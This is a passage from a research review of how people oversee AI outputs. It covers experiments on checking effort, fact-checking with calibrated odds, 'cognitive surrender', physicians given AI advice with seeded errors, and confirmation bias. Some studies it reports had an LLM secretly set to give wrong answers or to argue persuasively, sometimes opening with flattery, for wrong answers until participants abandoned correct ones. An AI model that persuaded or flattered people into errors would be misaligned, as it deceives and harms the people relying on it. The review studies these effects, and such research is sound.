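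The second study varied how hard the explanation was to check. Another 170 people received the path as a list of written directions (such as "left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted line, in both medium and large mazes, and about as many as people who had no explanation. This is better evidence for the cost-benefit view, since the written directions described the same path as the highlighted line and differed mainly in how much work they took to use.

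A third, exploratory study made the AI's mistakes easier to see. In one version the line stopped at the wall, and in another it turned blue after crossing the wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small and the blue line was close to an error warning, so the result mainly shows that people don't follow an AI when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

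In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. Because each person worked under both bonuses, a lack of ability or a fixed habit of deferring to machines can't explain the difference. Of the five studies, this one supports the cost-benefit view most clearly.

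In the last study, 76 people chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze with an explanation, for fewer credits. The lower payment rose or fell after each choice until the two options seemed about equally good. People gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more effort. They gave up about 17 more for the highlighted line in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions.

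Vasconcelos and colleagues think that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, people answered questions about a text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, they estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the ingredients, whose calories people then had to guess and add up. Such explanations don't make checking easier, so if people check only when it is worth the effort, the explanations should not change their behaviour.

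This account is plausible, but researchers could use it to explain away almost any null result. Before the maze studies, the same researchers had registered two experiments with questions about Wikipedia articles, using five paragraphs in the harder version instead of one. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Afterwards they argued that five paragraphs are easy to skim, and many participants had said they skimmed. They may be right, but an explanation based on effort needs a measure of effort that doesn't depend on the result. The mazes were also a low-stakes task that some people enjoyed, and every wrong suggestion came with an explanation that showed exactly where it failed, which real AI systems rarely provide.

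### Fact-checking with an AI that gives its odds

The maze participants had to estimate for themselves how often the AI was wrong. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) gave people that information for every output. They ran their first experiment in 2024 and describe it in a version of the paper revised in August 2026. In it, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated 70% were true, and told participants that the figures were reliable in this sense. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with their accuracy.

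The rule predicts that people will check most when the AI's probability is near 50% and least when it is near 0% or 100%. Participants roughly followed this pattern. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave a 50% chance, and their use of Google and other sources fell similarly.

People who skip a check because the AI is almost certainly right should accept its answer, but participants often didn't. Whenever the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they were less accurate than if they had followed it. They did better than the AI on the uncertain statements, getting 62% right when it gave a probability of 50%. Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%).

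Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and such mistakes were especially common among people who hadn't used any outside source. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite among radiologists, who trusted the AI too little and showed no sign of overconfidence.

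The experiment therefore supports the cost-benefit view of how much effort people put in, but not the assumption that they use the results of that effort sensibly. It also gives little reason to think that reduced effort causes many errors. In a second experiment, participants spent less time on each statement when they saw the AI's probabilities (44.6 seconds against 48.3) but were more accurate (72.3% against 68.9%). The loss of effort mattered most for statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, where the estimated chance that a person's own information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 across all statements.

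Effort can fall much more in other work. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%. According to a summary in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), the more experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when they had a better one. A better AI gives everyone less reason to check, but when experts stop checking, more knowledge goes unused.

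Human review may now reduce accuracy on the fact-checking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly with web access. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people would be right only 83.0% of the time if they responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. They would overrule more correct answers than wrong ones.

### When a reasonable choice harms someone else

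The loss in the checking rule is the reviewer's own, which may be much smaller than a patient's or client's. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check finds 80% of errors, and a missed error means a loss of 50 for the reviewer and 1,000 for the client. The check then prevents an expected loss of 0.4 for the reviewer and 8 for the client. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 3, the reviewer has good reason to skip a check that the client has good reason to want.

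*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this reasoning to programmers who review AI-written code. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even a programmer who means to be careful has a reason to skim. On this view, people may skim without being lazy or trusting the AI blindly.

Huang and colleagues show how a better AI can make this conflict worse. In their main example, a worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. Suppose the worker can't spot the AI's errors and loses 1 in effort by doing the task by hand. The worker still does it by hand, because the extra ten percentage points of accuracy are worth 1.4 to them. If the AI improves to 70%, the remaining advantage is worth only 0.7, so the worker hands the task over and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The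 employer loses 1.3 as a result, far more than the 0.3 it saves on the worker's effort.

AI can make decisions worse even when the person deciding bears the whole loss. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of people who choose how much information to gather. Suppose a right answer is worth 10, and someone without AI can either guess with 50% accuracy or reach 90% through research that takes effort equivalent to 3. Research is the better choice because it raises the expected gain, minus effort, from 5 to 6. Suppose an AI then offers an answer that is right 80% of the time, and the same research would raise that to 95%. Accepting the AI's answer yields 8 and doing the research yields only 6.5, so the person accepts it. Accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, but the person is better off because they save the effort of research.

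If reviewers check only when checking is worth the effort, telling them to be more careful will achieve little. An organisation would have to make checking quicker or easier, or give reviewers more to gain from it. In the model by Huang and colleagues, paying workers for verification that the employer can observe leads more of them to verify. A larger bonus for successful work has mixed effects, and for some workers it costs the employer more than it brings in.

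### What if people get the numbers wrong?

The main objection is that reviewers rarely know the quantities in the rule. They may underestimate a loss that appears months later in someone else's department, or expect a check to take longer than it would. The AI's error rate is especially hard to judge. A reviewer who has checked 20 outputs and found no errors still can't rule out an error rate of 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. In Lijo's example, a reviewer would have to check 352 outputs without finding an error to show that the rate is low enough to stop checking. A reviewer who stops sooner no longer collects the evidence that could correct a wrong estimate of the rate.

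Misjudging the error rate can waste a lot of time, and trusting the AI too much wastes more than trusting it too little. With Lijo's figures, a reviewer who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per output, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. One who believes it is ten times less reliable loses 7 minutes. Lijo also tested an AI model as the reviewer of another model's financial briefs, 30% of which contained an error. The reviewer let no errors through when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, always because it hadn't looked up the lines that would have exposed the mistake. People may behave differently, but the test shows that an understated error rate can be enough to let errors through.

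Defenders of the cost-benefit view can reply that the rule describes how people respond to the odds as they see them. A reviewer who wrongly puts the error rate at 1% should still check more when checking becomes easier or the stakes rise. The maze participants did, even though nobody had told them how accurate the AI was. In interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), AI users also said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. After repeated successes, further checking seemed less worthwhile to them.

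But if any failure to check can be put down to a mistaken belief, the view predicts nothing unless researchers measure what people believe. Some lapses also don't look like choices. A few of the same users realised only later that they had stopped paying attention, and one recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". The rule is even worse at explaining errors by people who have already checked. Some of Lyell and colleagues' medical students may have opened the drug reference, seen the warning and prescribed the dangerous medicine anyway. If so, saving effort can't explain why they followed the system, because they had already made the effort to check.

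## The case that people defer to AI even when they could check

Some people accept a wrong output even though they know enough to reject it and have time to check. On the third view, this happens because a fluent, confident answer replaces their own thinking, so they never use the knowledge or time that would have exposed the mistake. A pharmacist who would catch a tenfold overdose in a colleague's handwriting might approve it in a polished AI summary, because she treats the summary as a finished answer and doesn't work out what dose the patient needs.

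The cost-benefit view also allows for skilled people who don't check, but only because they have judged that checking isn't worth the effort. On the deference view, people don't make that judgment, so more time or expertise should help only if something first prompts them to think about the problem again.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) give the fullest recent statement of this view in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They build on psychology's familiar distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and add a System 3 for reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. Usually a feeling of doubt or conflict prompts people to move from intuition to deliberation. Shaw and Nave argue that a confident answer from an AI weakens this feeling, so people adopt the answer with little or no scrutiny. They call this *cognitive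 surrender*.

They distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which people deliberately hand over part of a task and stay in charge of the rest. Someone using a calculator, for example, still decides which sum to do. In surrender, the AI in effect makes the decision, and the person adopts it "as their own without recognizing the transfer has occurred", as Nave put it in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

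The line between surrender and automation bias is less clear. Shaw and Nave use "automation bias" for particular errors of omission and commission, and "surrender" for a broader dependence on AI that also occurs when the AI is right. But Mosier's older definition of automation bias, in which automated cues replace a vigilant search for information, already includes much of that dependence. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender can be rational, since people may do best to defer to a system that usually outperforms them.

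### Seven puzzles and an unreliable assistant

Their Study 1 gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. These puzzles are a good test of the third view because anyone who can add can check a proposed answer in seconds.

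One group of 121 participants worked alone. The other 238 could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle and use it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the usual intuitive error, at random, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

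People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat. They were also more confident, with an average rating of 77.0 out of 100 compared with 65.3 for people working alone, even though about half the assistant's answers were wrong. People whose assistant was wrong more often were not significantly less confident.

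The error acceptance rate of 79.8% overstates the assistant's effect, because its wrong answers were the ones that many people give unaided. A wrong assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If the assistant had no effect on the puzzles where people didn't consult it, accuracy fell by roughly 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528) on those where they did. So for every 100 times people consulted a wrong assistant, they followed it about 80 times but gave only about 27 fewer right answers than they would have alone. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

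A loss of 27 points is still large for puzzles that need only simple arithmetic. Participants were somewhat critical of the AI, overruling 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well.

It is harder to tell whether participants had stopped thinking, because Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from the final answer. Across their three studies, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time, and all of these cases counted as surrender. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but were still wrong 7.1% of the time. A person who works hard on a puzzle, arrives at the intuitive error and then finds that the assistant agrees would count as having surrendered. The knowledge view explains that person's mistake better than surrender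 does. The cost-benefit view can also explain Study 1, since people had little to gain from a right answer. Shaw and Nave tested a time limit, and then a reward with feedback, only in later experiments.

### Trust in AI and the ability to reason

Participants who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. By Shaw and Nave's estimates, if one person had an 80% chance of following a wrong answer, someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher (the distance from the average to roughly the top sixth) would have a 93% chance. Someone who instead scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test would have a 48% chance.

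People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better when the assistant was wrong. They consulted it less, but when they did open the chat, they weren't reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer. They may have done better more because they avoided the assistant than because they scrutinised its answers.

The link with trust may reflect deference, and Beck and colleagues likewise found that attitudes to AI predicted how well people caught errors in their labelling task. But Shaw and Nave's participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, when anyone who had caught the assistant in a mistake had a reason to report less trust. Lower trust may therefore be partly a result of catching errors. Trust is also partly a belief that AI is usually right, and anyone who believes that has a good reason to follow its advice.

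The result for reasoning ability fits the knowledge view at least as well, since better reasoners are more likely to reach the right answer on their own.

### Physicians trained to question AI

Laboratory puzzles are very different from work done by trained professionals, where mistakes matter. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025, which they describe in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

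Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references. Half of the 44 physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, but around 70% of the physicians in both groups did, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

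Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given advice with seeded errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

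Half the cases in the second group came with sound advice, so these averages understate the effect of the errors. If the physicians did as well on those cases as the error-free group did, the whole 14.4-point gap in leading diagnoses came from the other three cases, where it would be about 29 points. That would be a serious loss, but the physicians would still have found the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with seeded errors.

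The trial doesn't show how much the flawed advice lowered physicians' scores, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. If physicians would have scored 75% without AI, the flawed advice lowered their scores by less than 2 points, and most of the gap between the groups reflects the benefit of correct advice. If they would have scored 85%, the flawed advice caused nearly the whole gap.

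The result also doesn't show that the physicians deferred to the AI. Some may not have known the right diagnosis, and others may have thought a further search unnecessary. The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to errors after 20 hours of training, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Doctors also ignore good advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier trial in which doctors with an LLM did worse than the LLM alone, although they would have matched its score by deferring to it.

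### Deference or a sensible guess?

People may accept most of an AI's answers because they reasonably expect it to be right. The AI in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) was right 75% of the time, and when participants overruled it, they added errors more than twice as often as they removed them. They would have made fewer errors by accepting every answer. But that would still not be good reviewing, since *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats reliance as appropriate only when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

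To separate deference from a sensible guess, researchers must first exclude cases where the person already agreed with the AI, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does. They must then change what people know about the AI. Someone making a sensible guess should follow the AI less after learning that it is often wrong, and should give the same weight to a human adviser with the same record, while someone who defers should keep following the AI.

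In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI got wrong to try to rule out sensible guesses. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. Where no money was at stake, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. It also raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

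Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who expects a chatbot to know about films is acting reasonably on a mistaken belief, and several leading models did often answer most of these questions correctly. The fall in right answers does show that the AI's answers replaced some that people knew or could have worked out. If people had used the AI only where they had no idea, they would have kept the answers they could get right alone, but they lost about 18 of these per 100 questions.

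Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, come closer to a real test because they varied what people could learn about the AI. Participants answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer. The LLM argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

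In one experiment, 123 students discussed questions with an LLM and learned the right answer after each discussion. On the last question, the LLM persuaded 95% of those for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. Another 128 students had the same discussions without learning the answers, and the LLM persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, respectively. Students therefore sensibly took the LLM's record into account when they could see it, but the record made no detectable difference without feedback.

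The 61% is harder to defend as a sensible guess. When a question has two answers and the adviser has always been wrong, its disagreement is a reason to keep one's own answer. Chance explains part of the figure, because these students were unsure of the last question and about 40% would have switched at random. Earlier experience with AI may explain more. Someone whose experience amounted to nine right answers out of ten would, after four more errors, still expect the LLM to be right 9 times in 14, or 64%. But when asked after the last question whether they would follow the LLM's advice in a real situation, the students who had used the consistently wrong one rated it only 2.5 out of 7. Some of them seem to have followed an adviser they didn't consider reliable, although they may have trusted it more before the last question.

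Jones and colleagues then ran an experiment with 420 students in which the last question was one that each student had answered correctly, with average confidence of 95%. Some students had a discussion with the LLM, while others saw only a single line giving its answer. After the discussion, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after the single line. Both groups knew which answer the LLM favoured, so beliefs about its general accuracy can't easily explain the gap, and the discussion itself must have had an effect.

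The LLM seems to have talked many participants out of a right answer while they were still considering it. It probably didn't stop them from thinking, since they asked probing questions in half of all the conversations across the experiments and openly disagreed in 31%. That is a failure to resist a bad argument, which isn't what Shaw and Nave mean by surrender. An LLM instructed to persuade is also harder to resist than an ordinary assistant that is mistaken.

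Other results suggest that presentation matters apart from the quality of the argument. When the LLM flattered participants in its first message, the odds that it would win them over were about 2.5 times as high. However, Jones and colleagues didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't say it caused the agreement. In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions increased reliance mainly on the wrong predictions.

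A last experiment by Jones and colleagues compared LLMs with human advisers. Participants advised by an LLM chose its answer in 83% of trials, while those advised by a human did so in 65%. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. They followed the advice about as often as those who didn't think so (51% against 47%), so participants were not simply favouring machines. The LLM's messages were roughly four times as long as the humans' and used far more mathematics, which may explain its advantage. Participants also followed the LLM less when it had made mistakes. On the last question, over 90% followed an LLM that had been right on every earlier question, compared with 55% for one that had been right on half.

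Two other experiments fit poorly with the idea that people generally defer to AI. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers, who knew the AI's odds for each statement, overruled it too often when it was fairly certain. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help gave up a correct first answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. They failed to use good advice more often, missing 3.9% of their chances to benefit from it. They abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time when several AIs gave the same wrong answer, but agreement between advisers is normally a good reason to reconsider.

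Those teams had settled on an answer before they took the advice, while Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before thinking about the puzzle. If surrender happens because people never start to think, asking for a first answer may prevent it. This makes a decisive experiment hard to design, because researchers need to know what people would have answered and how reliable they think the AI is, but asking them beforehand may change how they respond to the advice. Researchers could ask only a random half of the participants. If those who weren't asked accepted many more wrong answers, despite having the same skill, time and information about the AI, that would be strong evidence that people defer when they could have checked.

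## Whether expertise still protects when an error fits what the expert expects

People who simply defer to an AI should accept its wrong answers whether or not those answers fit what they already think. The other two views predict that experts will be good at rejecting errors that surprise them and much worse at rejecting errors they expected. On the knowledge view, experts catch errors that conflict with what they know, so they should miss an error that matches a mistake of their own. On the cost-benefit view, an answer seems safer when the AI and the reviewer agree, so the reviewer has less reason to check it.

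### How agreement ends the search

Suppose a radiologist judges a shadow on a scan to be harmless, and the AI does too. She treats this as a second opinion in her favour, becomes more confident and moves on without looking at the older scans. This is the *confirmation effect*, the tendency to accept an output, or to check it less, because it fits what one already believes. The agreement saves her time if she was right, but it also gives her less reason to look again if she was wrong.

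In a doctoral thesis on how clinicians work with AI, Rosenbacke (2025) calls the second outcome a *false confirmation*. In a *false conflict*, the negative consultation described earlier, a clinician abandons a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice. In a *true conflict* error, a mistaken clinician ignores correct advice.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* studied clinicians who saw several kinds of AI information while planning treatment. When they agreed with the information, it most often matched a plan they had already made. One clinician, who had decided against giving a patient fluids, saw that most others had done the same and said this gave "a little reassurance". In the three experiments in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians who were more certain at the start asked for less information and changed their diagnosis less often when new facts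 came in. Their certainty may have been justified, though, so asking for less information isn't necessarily a mistake.

### What agreement is worth

The AI should reassure the radiologist less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. They will both be wrong on about 4 questions if their mistakes are independent, but might both be wrong on 15 if the same cases are difficult for both.

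| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| They disagree | 32 | 10 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 94% | 83% |

If the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently, their agreement raises the chance that the doctor is right from 80% to 94%, but only to 83% if they mostly make the same mistakes. If the doctor investigates every disagreement, always finds the right answer, and never checks a case where the AI agrees, the doctor accepts 4 of the AI's 20 errors when mistakes are independent and 15 when they are mostly shared. The error acceptance rate rises from 20% to 75%, although neither the doctor nor the AI has become less accurate.

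A doctor who weighs the time a check takes against the time it saves can make this mistake too. The check in the earlier example takes 3 minutes and finds 80% of errors, each of which would waste 50 minutes. A doctor who assumes independence puts the chance that an agreed answer is wrong at 6%, so the check seems to save only 2.4 minutes on average, less than it takes. If the real chance is 17%, the doctor has overestimated how much agreement means, and the check would save 6.7 minutes.

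*AI and XAI second opinion* (2025) advises physicians to make their decision before they consult an AI. This stops the AI's answer from shaping the physician's first opinion, so agreement between them is stronger evidence that the decision is correct. Deciding first doesn't help with mistakes that the physician and the AI would each make independently.

### Do experts allow for the overlap?

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested this with 372 Danish primary care physicians, who read short descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. In one part of the experiment, they saw two results for each patient, one from a dipstick urine test and one from a hypothetical AI tool. The two always pointed the same way. One group learned that the AI had not used the dipstick result, so the results were separate pieces of evidence. The other group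 learned, and was reminded with every patient, that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account.

The second group should have changed its estimates less. With the accuracy figures some physicians saw, two separate positive results should raise a 50% chance of infection to 86%, while a positive AI result that already includes the dipstick should raise it to only 75%. But both groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about −3 to +3 percentage points. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the difference would have been 7.3 points.

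Neither result was the physician's own judgment, so this part of the experiment doesn't show that experts also double-count an AI's agreement with their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied that case with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities for various conditions. The radiologists and the AI used the same image, so much of their evidence overlapped. In the statistical model that best described their answers, the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading and gave it too little weight.

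A person can make both mistakes at once, treating the AI's answer as separate evidence while also giving it too little weight. Suppose a condition is 50% likely before the X-ray, and a faint mark on the image makes a radiologist 80% sure of it, which is odds of 4 to 1. The AI reaches the same 80% from the same mark, so it adds no new evidence and she should stay at 80%. If she counts it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds (4 × 4 = 16) and becomes 94% sure. If she counts it as separate evidence but gives it half weight, she multiplies by the square root of 4 instead (4 × 2 = 8) and becomes 89% sure, which is still too confident.

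Now suppose the AI has separate evidence against the condition, with odds of 1 to 4. She should drop to 50%, but if she gives that evidence half weight, she stops at 67%. The same habits make her too confident when the AI repeats her own evidence and too slow to change her mind when it has new evidence.

### Advice that matches an expert's own mistake

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for false confirmation in 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with help from a real AI model. A ten-second timer ran for half of the images in each round.

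In their main analysis, Rosbach and colleagues compared two groups of cases in which the pathologist's first and final estimates were both wrong by more than 5 percentage points. In one group, the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In the other, it was more than 15 points away. When the AI's estimate roughly matched the first one, its weight in the final estimate was 0.60, against 0.25 for the pathologist's first estimate. When it was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Average confidence was also higher when the two matched, at 3.87 out of 5 against 3.24.

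This fits the confirmation effect, but the choice of cases probably exaggerates it. When the AI correctly disagreed with pathologists, those who followed it usually ended up with a good estimate, and the analysis left those cases out. It kept the cases in which they stuck to their own wrong estimate, which makes pathologists look more resistant to disagreement than they were. Higher confidence may also have a simpler cause, since people and AI models probably agree more often on images that look easy.

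People in other professions also prefer AI advice that matches their own judgement. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students advice from a mock AI on how to assess and prioritise patients. Participants trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their own diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of advice that didn't match. *Just like I thought* reports the same preference among street-level bureaucrats, the officials who apply public policy to individual cases.

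Preferring advice that matches one's own judgment isn't necessarily a bias. In the earlier example, an expert who was right 90% of the time did best to overrule an AI that was right 80% of the time when they disagreed, provided their mistakes were independent. When those two agree, the AI is right in 97% of cases, so the expert is correct to trust matching advice more. The preference does harm when the expert and the AI make the same mistakes, and the experts in these experiments had no easy way to know whether they did.

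False confirmation, in which an AI agrees with an expert's mistake, may account for a large share of the errors that remain in finished work. Rosbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. The AI didn't cause most of these errors, because the clinician had already made the mistake, but the patient lost the chance that a second opinion would expose it.

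### Greek teachers and a harsh mark

An expert may accept a wrong answer because it fits their own view or because it came from an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. Within each group, some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, while everything else was the same.

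When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error under the human label. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been off by 3 points, so on average teachers removed 54% of the error when they thought it was a colleague's and 47% when they thought it was an AI's. Most of the uncorrected error was therefore present under either label.

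Lenient marks left larger errors, 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label. The adjusted difference between the labels was not significant, but its confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) was wide enough to include an effect as large as the AI label had on harsh marks. However, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks in a joint analysis.

The usual confirmation effect can't explain why the label mattered. The work and the mark were identical, so a 5 fitted the teachers' opinion of the work equally well whoever had supposedly given it. Lack of knowledge can't explain it either, because the list showed which answers were right. The result looks more like deference, though selective, since the AI label didn't make teachers more likely to accept lenient marks.

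One possible reason is that a strict mark fits what people expect from a competent machine. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The evidence for this is weak. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks to the grader's perceived ability, but the teachers rated ability after marking the work. On average, they also rated the algorithm as less able than the human colleague, even when the mark was harsh. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they left the AI's mark alone because the AI seemed more competent.

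Having a postgraduate degree did not visibly protect the teachers. The label had a clear effect on those with a postgraduate degree, those under 51 and those who felt confident with technology, but no clear effect on the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, and a degree doesn't measure skill at marking.

### When the AI supplies the expectation

The teachers could see at once what the right mark was, but physicians in two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) had to learn from results that an AI was wrong. In the first, 105 physicians each saw 60 imaginary patients with a fictional disease. An AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were uninformative, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient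 and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. Because the drug worked equally well for everyone, leaving 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated meant six to seven lost recoveries per physician, compared with fewer than two among the "highly sensitive" patients.

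In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 0.

The physicians' own choices made the false labels harder to detect. In the first experiment, they left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. They mostly saw treatment followed by recovery, as the label had led them to expect. However, ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered, so some physicians may have rated how often treated patients got better instead of how much the drug helped. That would also explain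 the high ratings, but not the difference between the two groups of patients.

Trust in the AI doesn't seem to explain the pattern. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their view of its reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug. Earlier experiments by Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public, who weren't explicitly told that the classification came from an AI. A label from any source might therefore have the same effect, but the experiments with physicians didn't test this, because they had no group with human labels and no group without labels. Because the disease was invented, the physicians' medical knowledge was of little use. They could rely only on their general ability to learn from evidence, which didn't protect them.

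### Experts who give the AI too little weight

Experts who resist contradiction also miss good advice. The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy. The predictions helped when the AI's confidence was very high or the radiologist was unsure, but reduced accuracy when the AI's confidence was low or the radiologist was confident. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve the radiologists' readings.

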